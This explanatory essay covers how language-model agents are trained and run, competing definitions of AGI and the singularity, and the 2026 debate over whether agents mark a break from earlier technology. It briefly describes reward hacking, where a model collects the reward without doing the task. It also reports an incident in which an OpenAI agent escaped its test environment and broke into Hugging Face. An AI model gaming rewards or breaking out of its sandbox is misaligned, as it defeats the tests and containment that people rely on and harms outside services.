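# Are today's AI agents a break from earlier technology, or capable coding tools?

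## How a text predictor becomes an agent that works toward a goal

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and then run them as agents. In an agent, the model's output triggers actions such as editing a file or running a test, and the results go back to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent meets a stated goal or reaches a limit. Since late 2025 some researchers, investors and company heads have said such agents already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on most definitions means a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some also say that a technological singularity has begun, in which machines improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. Others regard the same agents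 as powerful but ordinary software tools, strong mainly in code and other work that a computer can check.

### Pretraining

Software first cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

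loss = average over all positions of −log p(next token | preceding text)

Suppose the text is "the cat sat down" and each word is one token. After "the", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. After "the cat", it gives "sat" 0.25, and after "the cat sat", it gives "down" 0.125. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so it is 1.39. If an adjustment to the model raises the probability of "down" to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.92.

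*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes a short proof that minimising this loss is the same as maximising the probability the model assigns to the whole training text. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text, so a perfectly pretrained model would imitate its sources perfectly.

Leading companies publish little about how they train their models, but a group of Swiss universities releases the data, code and training recipes for its smaller, less capable Apertus models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that the first generation was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, and that the new version added two to four trillion more, including images and audio.

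### Instructions and rewards

A pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to example conversations, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a request. Apertus 1.5 trained on about 3.7 million text examples at this stage, roughly a fifth of them code and tool use. In the tool examples, the model learns to write a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Xu and colleagues excluded the tools' outputs from the loss so that the model learns to use results but not to make them up. They also added tool descriptions to 131,557 conversations that call no tool, because a model doesn't learn to ignore tools if it sees them only when it has to use them.

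Many developers then add preference tuning, which shifts the model toward answers that score higher with human raters or with a model that predicts their ratings. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that for reasoning and agent work, developers often skip this step and go straight to reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check easily and reliably.

During training, the model makes several attempts at a problem and ordinary software scores each one. For Apertus, a checker compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases, rewarding code only if it passed every test. If two of eight attempts pass, training raises the probability of the tokens in those two and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six. The smaller Apertus model made about a million attempts this way.

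Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning scores the results of text the model produces. If most programmers make the same off-by-one mistake, reproducing it lowers the pretraining loss, but in reinforcement learning it fails the test and gets no reward. A correct solution gets the full reward even if nobody has written it before, so a model trained this way no longer only imitates its training text. Flaws in the test can also let the model get the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, includes defences against it.

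Researchers dispute how much new ability this stage creates. It can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, so its results depend heavily on the model's earlier training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose earlier training was less dense in worked reasoning.

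Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where the gain from reinforcement learning comes from. The training raised a small Qwen model's success rate, on single attempts at 120 problems from an American mathematics competition, from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the original model write the answers, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% by itself. So in this case the training mostly changed a few token choices, and the pretrained model could supply the rest of the text. Those few changes still had large effects, making the answers nearly twice as long. The experiment covers only small models and mathematics, so it is hard to know how far the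 results apply to the much larger models inside commercial agents.

The extra length consists of written-out reasoning. The network performs a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, and each token it writes becomes input for the next one, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and keep partial results. Zhang and colleagues' model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a check of an earlier step, about 0.3 times per answer before training and 5.7 times after. Apertus has a setting that turns such reasoning on or off, and using it raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 percentage points. But when Xu and colleagues tested training on examples of written-out reasoning, about a quarter of the model's reasoning texts degenerated into repetition, and the model followed instructions less well.

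### One bug fix, step by step

Up to this point the model only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model, meaning the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools, manages the model's input and enforces permissions. A harness can be very small. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a working coding agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python.

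*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a request to use a tool or a final message. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, because the model keeps nothing between calls. The input and output of each call must together fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can handle.

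Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks its coding agent, Claude Code, to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The table shows four passes of the loop for this request.

| Pass | What enters the context | What the model emits | What the harness executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request | A request to run the tests | Runs them; three fail |
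| 2 | The test output | Requests to read auth.ts and its test file | Reads both files |
| 3 | The contents of both files | An edit to auth.ts and a request to rerun the tests | Changes the file and runs the tests; all three pass |
| 4 | The result of the edit and the new test output | A short message reporting the fix, with no tool request | Ends the loop and returns the message with the cost |

The run ends because the last reply contains no tool request. The user can also cap the number of passes or the spending, and a cap of two passes would have stopped this run before the edit. The bug may remain after either kind of stop. Valente gave his agent ten small maintenance tasks, once each, using a cheap model, and it solved eight. In one of the two it failed, the agent had to make a shop program reject incomplete orders. Its patch passed every test it could run, but a hidden test showed that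 the program still raised the wrong type of error when a customer record had no ID.

Some harnesses add a further check. In Claude Code, a user can set a completion condition. Whenever the working model stops, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a second model, which, according to Anthropic, classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. The second model cannot run commands or open files, so it can confirm a condition such as "all tests pass" only if the first model has run the tests and the output appears in the conversation.

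### What the model has learned and what programmers wrote

The model's learned weights determine which file to read, what edit to make and when to stop. Conventional code runs the loop, executes commands, and enforces the permission rules and spending cap.

The goal of a particular run is in the context as text, not in the weights. Training gives the model only a general tendency to continue a request with steps that fulfil it. This matters in long runs because the harness replaces older material with a summary when the context window is nearly full. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that this happens at about 80% of a 200,000-token window in the early-2026 version of Claude Code that it tested, and at about 90% of a 272,000-token window in OpenAI's agent. The summary may omit instructions from early in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a project file that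 the harness inserts into every request.

The run doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent has not learned from the bug the way a programmer would. Valente's agent starts each run with an empty memory. Claude Code saves the conversation to disk, and a user can reopen it later, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that a new session starts without that history. Only text carries over: the edited code, the project file, and notes that the agent saves for itself. The harness loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes.

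The model and the harness are not fully separate in practice, because developers now tune each to suit the other. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that adapts the harness's tools while reinforcement learning changes the model. Removing the adapted tools afterwards, with the weights unchanged, lowered the success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can also change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. A test score therefore measures a particular combination of model and harness.

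### Comparison with earlier software

A compiler translates a program from one formal language into another, following rules its programmers wrote. The source code determines what the output must do, and the same input normally gives the same result. An agent starts from a plain-language request that leaves most details open, and it may write a different program each time. Compilers are among the tools it uses.

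Code-completion tools such as the first version of GitHub Copilot (2021) already used language models. The editing software selected some nearby code, the model proposed a continuation at the cursor, and the programmer accepted or rejected it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) identifies tool calls as the difference between these tools and agents, because they let an agent explore a project and collect its own context. The agent also receives the results of running the code it wrote.

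Expert systems were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. MYCIN, a forerunner developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, chained together several hundred if-then rules that its builders had drawn from physicians. A user could ask which rules led to a conclusion, but the program could do nothing outside those rules. A language model covers far more subjects, but it has no list of rules to inspect.

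Program synthesis is closer to what coding agents do. A synthesiser takes a formal specification, or examples of inputs and outputs, and searches for a program that fits. GenProg, a repair system from 2009, made random changes to a faulty program, ran the tests on each variant and made new variants from the most successful. A coding agent also proposes changes and tests them, but its proposals come from a model trained on a great deal of human-written code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, cites evidence that repair with language models fixes a far larger share of benchmark bugs than GenProg did.

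AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a similar training sequence. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. This let it surpass the players it had imitated, a decade before today's agents. But it could only play Go, a game with exact rules and an unambiguous result.

Today's agents differ from these systems in how general they are. One set of weights serves many tasks, the user states the goal in ordinary language, and the model can operate software that nobody adapted for it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested this by giving a coding agent a command line and access to a fictional company's business-management system, with only rudimentary examples of how the system stored its data. The agent, which ran on models from 2025,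 wrote its own scripts to create orders, choose suppliers and issue invoices. It scored above 80% on the easy scenarios but did much worse as the constraints multiplied. When told to buy only from American suppliers, it filtered the suppliers' names for words such as "American", although the system recorded their countries.

The rest of the design is old. Thermostats act, measure the result and act again. Generating candidates and testing them is a standard form of search, and programmers ran automated tests long before language models existed. The harnesses are conventional too. Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven of them, roughly four million lines, and found hand-written loops and plain text search. None used the numerical similarity search that many other language-model applications use to find relevant documents.

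## What counts as AGI, a singularity or an ordinary technology

Whether today's agents are AGI depends partly on what the term means, and its users have never agreed on a definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could do almost any job that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001.

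### Four definitions of AGI

Legg went on to give general intelligence a mathematical form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and the rewards can total at most 1. The agent's score is a weighted sum over every such environment that a computer could simulate:

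Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Suppose a specialist earns 0.9 in one 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 everywhere. If the only other environment is a 12-bit one, the specialist scores higher, at 0.00088 against 0.00073. If there are three 12-bit environments, the generalist scores higher, at 0.00103. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would have been useless if the rules of chess had changed.

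A language model can at least attempt a game with changed rules, so in this sense it is far more general than Deep Blue. The formula can't settle much more than that. No program can compute K exactly, so researchers can only approximate a real system's score, and the formula sets no threshold for AGI.

Legg and others at Google DeepMind later proposed thresholds for AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They rate a system's performance as "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "exceptional" (the 99th) or "superhuman". They also class each system as narrow or general. A compiler is narrow and not AI, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow but superhuman. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks,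 including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other things. Their 2025 revision still lists no public system as competent AGI, although its examples date from 2023. They don't specify which tasks count or what share a system must pass, so the framework can't be used to rate the much stronger models of late 2026 definitively. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to having only two grades of generality and propose five. An agent that writes code very well and runs business software fairly well fits neither of the framework's two grades.

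This framework has a separate scale for autonomy, from "AI as a tool" to "AI as an agent". A system at the top level is fully autonomous and consults people when appropriate. Morris and colleagues regard such systems as not yet available. Their definition of "agent" requires much more than a model acting in a loop.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues point out that some parts of intelligence have no well-defined economic value, and that a system might be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing. The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay about the models of early 2026, takes the definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and concludes that this was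 clearly not the case. In summer 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* to employers who had cut staff because of AI and were hiring again.

A fourth definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

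| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
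| Total | 27% | 57% |

The models score zero on memory storage because their weights stay fixed during use. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two totals on their website, so the often-repeated 57% describes a model that is now more than a year old. They also warn against relying on the total, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge AGI claims, notes that their definition leaves out independent action and doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough to count as AGI.

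Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a similar test of ten faculties. It would use private questions, so that none could have appeared in a model's training data, and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate for this and give no scores for real systems.

The two proposals treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its harness, while Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and external search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. An agent that keeps good notes might therefore pass one memory test and fail the other. The harness can greatly affect a score. The research consultancy Forrester reports in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a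 set of unfamiliar games, with the test organisers' harness, and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. Earlier frontier models had scored about 1%.

### What a singularity would be

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* traces the idea of a singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. The argument most people now have in mind comes from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which Marcus quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

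The science-fiction author and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. In passages quoted by Live Science, he expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution and perhaps to surprise even the researchers involved. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the idea, gives the term another meaning. Marcus cites an interview in which Kurzweil describes people merging with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and becoming much smarter.

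Apart from Kurzweil's merger, these accounts treat three conditions as one, though they need not occur together. The conditions are self-sustaining improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human contribution; unpredictability, in which people can no longer forecast what the technology will do next; and loss of control, in which people can't stop or redirect it. An agent in a badly secured test environment can escape control without improving itself. AI systems might also build their own successors slowly enough for people to follow the process and halt it.

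### Transformative AI and general-purpose technology

Some researchers prefer to define AI by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, whose definition Todd reports, calls AI transformative if it can cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such a system wouldn't have to be general, so an AI that was superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs might qualify. Todd notes that the definition doesn't identify which abilities would have this effect, which makes it hard to apply in advance.

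A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives three conditions for a technology to change society at large: it improves over time, becomes pervasive, and gives rise to complementary innovations. Today's language models clearly improve over time, and coding agents are an innovation built on them. Measuring how pervasive the models are requires usage data.

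Todd observes that economies kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity, computers and the internet arrived. On that view, a general-purpose technology sustains the growth rate, while transformative AI would raise it. AI could therefore matter as much as electricity and still be an ordinary technology in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's sense, meaning that people stay in control and adoption takes decades.

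### The case that AGI has arrived

The most careful version is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Its argument has roughly five steps.

They first assume that humans have general intelligence. They also assume that this intelligence comes in degrees and that many features of human thinking are not essential to it, so a machine need not resemble a person or exceed all people. Their third premise is that observers should judge machines as they judge one another, from accumulated behaviour rather than one decisive test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, where three of the four work, describes the resulting tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at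 academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

In the fourth step, Chen and colleagues conclude from the evidence that models have passed the first two tiers. In a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and guess who is human, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Models have also earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and generated hypotheses that later experiments confirmed. Finally, Chen and colleagues reject the explanation that models only appear intelligent, on the grounds that its supporters revise it after each success. They conclude, in the passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial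 General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist.

The Turing test result is weaker evidence than it looks. TechCentral, a South African news site, reports that GPT-4.5 scored 73% when instructed to adopt a persona and make human-style mistakes, but only 36% without those instructions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the test measures human gullibility.

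The more serious problem is the move from the third step to the fourth. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we infer that she can also plan a journey or learn a new job, because in people these abilities tend to go together. They need not go together in a model whose training included enormous numbers of mathematical problems. High scores on selected tasks support a claim of general intelligence only if performance is similar on tasks nobody selected, and GPT-5's scores suggest that in 2025 it was not. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, adds that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", although "AGI" implies much more.

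Robin Sloan, a novelist and programmer, makes a weaker claim, which needs less evidence. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) treats "general" as the decisive word. Earlier landmark systems each did only the one thing engineers had built them to do. Language models turned out to do a vast range of things that nobody had specifically trained them for, which surprised even their makers. Sloan dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 did better on many language tasks than models trained for those tasks. He has no doubt that those researchers would have called the models of 2026 AGI if they had seen them then. He grants that the models can't act in the physical world and still fail at many symbolic tasks, but argues that generality never required being able to do everything.

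This is a sound argument that language models are a different kind of system from AlphaGo. But by Sloan's definition, AGI arrived before anyone had built a useful coding agent, so the label implies little about what current systems can do.

Sequoia Capital's *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which it calls a functional definition. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, and its essay ends with advice to founders on what to sell. The definition has three ingredients: knowledge from pretraining, reasoning from extra computation while the model answers, and iteration from agents that work through many steps. The essay says Claude Code and other coding agents supplied the iteration around the turn of 2026. In its main example, a founder asks an agent to find a candidate for a job explaining the company's product to software developers. The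 agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following online, looks for signs that they might leave their employers, and drafts an email to one person after 31 minutes.

The story illustrates the loop well, including how the agent changed its approach when job titles didn't help. But it contains no evidence that the candidate was suitable or willing to move, and the agent's main clue was that she had been posting less. The essay acknowledges that agents still hallucinate, lose context and confidently pursue wrong paths, and it put their reliable working time at about 30 minutes at the time. The definition also doesn't specify how many fields "figuring things out" must cover, so an agent that can do it in only a few could qualify.

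In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived, with GPT-6 Astra. He did not define AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that his post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training, and that Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. According to TechSpot, Huang had made a similar announcement in March and had since called the milestone senseless.

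### The case that it has not

Todd accepts that current models are impressively general, but argues that the best-known definitions of AGI require human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, and that models do worse than almost everyone on some of them. His examples from early 2026 include projects lasting more than a couple of days, visual navigation, dealing with people who are trying to cheat, learning from long experience, and estimating their own confidence. Some people who say AGI is already here reply that the models are intelligent enough and only need a better harness. Todd answers that some of the weaknesses seem to be in the models themselves, and that if nobody has built the right harness, the complete system doesn't exist yet.

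Parts of his list are out of date. With a suitable harness, a model can now work out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which takes visual reasoning and some learning during play. Models have improved less at learning from long experience. Forrester, which regards Astra as a form of AGI, reports that the model lost what it had learned during the games when the run ended.

Marcus sets a higher bar, using ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. In the summer of 2026, about 18 months after the bet, Marcus counted no more than two that AI could do.

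Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, and they think its fluent language misleads people into seeing a mind that is catching up with ours. If they are right, "human-level AI has arrived" and "human-level AI is five years away" are both badly formed. The practical response is to report a profile of separate abilities, as Burnell and Hendrycks both recommend. A profile can still support a claim of AGI if a system reaches human level on every part of it.

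### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. Chen and colleagues compare the sceptics' position to a theory that always predicts failure just beyond the latest achievement. The forum post *AGI is Here* makes the charge more concrete by listing what its author would have required of AGI in 2018, such as novel reasoning, planning and pursuing goals. It concludes that the models of February 2026 meet these requirements. Forrester makes the same charge against Marcus, who helped write the ten-ability definition and then appealed to the ten tasks of his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

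Marcus can reply that he agreed to those tasks well before the models he judges by them existed. Forrester still has a point, since a well-educated adult does not make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and a system could fail the bet yet satisfy the definition Marcus signed. Todd is less open to this objection because the threshold in "Levels of AGI" has been the median skilled adult since 2023. He can answer that people who announce AGI have lowered the bar. Sequoia, for instance, published its definition in the same essay in which it announced AGI.

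Forrester also published its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and has applied them consistently. But it uses "competent AGI" to mean a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, while Morris and colleagues use the term for a system that matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks.

Sloan suspects that AI companies avoid saying they have achieved AGI because a goal that keeps receding brings in more money. He wants people to focus on the technology they already have. Todd fears that declaring AGI early will make people complacent. If they believe AGI has arrived and life has barely changed, they may not prepare for systems that would change it much more.

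### The singularity claims of 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast published on 25 July 2026 that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity. Marcus complained that none of them had defined "singularity", though he thought Hassabis's phrase was safer.

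Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was asked whether he thought the moment had come and replied, "No, and nor does Altman." TechCentral, citing *Forbes*, explains that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week from *Business Insider*, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks continual learning is missing. He compares current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. He also warns that people might pass the threshold without noticing, just as someone falling into a black hole would notice nothing special at the point of no return. Seth observes that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point to someone standing on it, so the feeling that change has suddenly sped up is poor evidence either way.

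Marcus argues that AI has not reached a singularity in any of these senses. No machine surpasses all people at everything, as Good's argument requires, and nobody has merged with a computer in Kurzweil's sense. Marcus also doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee, and he says people still have control because they can switch the systems off.

This last point bears on an incident that July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Marcus stresses that a person had launched the agent and that OpenAI's usual safeguards were not in place. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the environment was not properly sealed. Both explanations count against a runaway machine, and the agent was pursuing a benchmark goal that people had set. But TechCentral reports that OpenAI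 did not identify the agent as its own until days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. An off switch is of little use while nobody knows that the agent has escaped, so OpenAI did lose control of it, though only temporarily, and the agent did not improve itself.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

A dispute is about words if the two sides would accept all the same observations and still disagree. Sloan and Todd come close to this. Both describe the models as remarkably general and list serious failures, and Todd writes that anyone who wants to call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI may do so. Such disputes start easily because definitions of AGI vary widely. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition that requires an AI to exceed the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, while GPT-3 was enough to meet Sloan's.

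They do disagree on a factual question, whether human-level breadth is a real threshold. Todd holds that AI below this threshold remains a tool that makes people more productive, while AI above it acts more like additional workers and could speed up research and economic growth enormously. If capabilities stay very uneven, there may be no such threshold, and large effects could begin in a few fields long before AI matches people in the rest.

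Two South Africans questioned by TechCentral had a clearer factual dispute. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner in an investment firm, and Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science, both take recursive self-improvement as the mark of a singularity. Sidley believes it has begun, because he expects Claude to design and write the next version of Claude with little human oversight. Rosman would not say so with confidence. Anthropic disclosed that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. This doesn't settle the dispute, because designing a successor also involves choices about architecture, training data and evaluation. Rosman adds that most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, so outsiders depend on what those companies disclose.

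### Five tests of a break

Whatever we call today's AI agents, five factual questions bear on whether they are a break from earlier technology: how general they are, how autonomously they work, whether they produce new knowledge, how much they accelerate AI research, and how much they affect the economy.

How general a system is depends on how badly it does at its weakest tasks, so a high average or an impressive best result is a poor guide. Today's agents would be a break from earlier technology if one system could match skilled adults at most cognitive work, including work that no program can check, without anyone adapting it to each field. If performance drops sharply outside code, mathematics and similar tasks, "capable coding tool" is the better description.

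Autonomy should be measured by how much people have to contribute to each piece of finished work. A long run alone does not demonstrate it, because an agent can loop for days on a task that a person has specified in full and will inspect afterwards. Stronger evidence would be an agent that pursues a loosely stated goal for weeks, detects its own mistakes and requests help when it needs it.

AI has already produced new knowledge in mathematics. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra generated the results, and the company verified them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Todd's judgement that models were weaker than experts at novel research no longer holds for mathematics. It also matters who chose the problems, how much people guided the work, and whether AI does as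 well in fields where confirming an idea takes a laboratory and several years.

Todd suggests that AI has automated AI research at a laboratory only if giving up AI would slow progress more than dismissing all the human researchers would. The share of code that AI writes isn't enough to show this, because writing code may not be the step that limits progress. Even if AI greatly sped up research, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating, because that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

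A general-purpose technology spreads across industries and raises productivity gradually, as electricity did, while a transformative one pushes economic growth well above its usual rate. A small economic effect so far is weak evidence about what AI systems can do, because cost, law and habit can delay adoption for years.

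## Theoretical arguments about the limits of prediction and loops

Some critics think the design of language models settles the question, whatever the systems score on tests. They argue that a text predictor can only recombine text, that errors accumulate over a long task, that a network of fixed depth can't compute enough, and that a model whose weights never change can't learn from its work. Each argument starts from something true about these systems but also relies on a premise that only experiments can confirm.

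### Recombining text and modelling the world

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models produce text "without any reference to meaning". In their view, language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, which people work out partly from what they believe about the speaker's knowledge and intentions. They argue that because a model's training data contain only the forms, the model stitches together sequences from that data according to how those sequences tend to combine, and readers supply the coherence themselves.

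The usual reply is that predicting text well can require a model of whatever produced it. In a transcript of a chess game, the next move depends on where the pieces stand. A network that tracks the pieces will predict moves better than one that has only learned common sequences, so training can favour tracking the pieces.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses the standard example, a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe, a small second model, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different board, without changing the transcript, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar test on a language model that had gone through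 reinforcement learning, using 100 pairs of nearly identical board positions with different best moves. Copying late-layer activity from one position into the other made the model choose the first position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the copying. Copying activity from an unrelated position changed the move in only 12 cases.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests whether a model producing ordinary text prepares for a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen models sentences to continue, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can write "an" instead of the more common "a" only if it already represents the noun. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote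 "a".

Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the model using transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's computation as many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. At the word "is", before the model had written any article, they found active features for "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

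The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, including some that promote an article, rather than directly through a learned association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features during the intervention, the effect became much weaker. They also found the same mechanism when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number it had yet to work out, so the model isn't just treating "an accountant" as one long word.

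This is good evidence against the idea that a model only looks one word ahead, but it does not show that models plan far ahead. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time, but even they seldom shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme. Earlier research at Anthropic found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began a line ending in that word. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the result in two small open models and could change the rhyme only by intervening at the last position before it. Interventions at the line break, where Claude's planning had appeared, had no effect.

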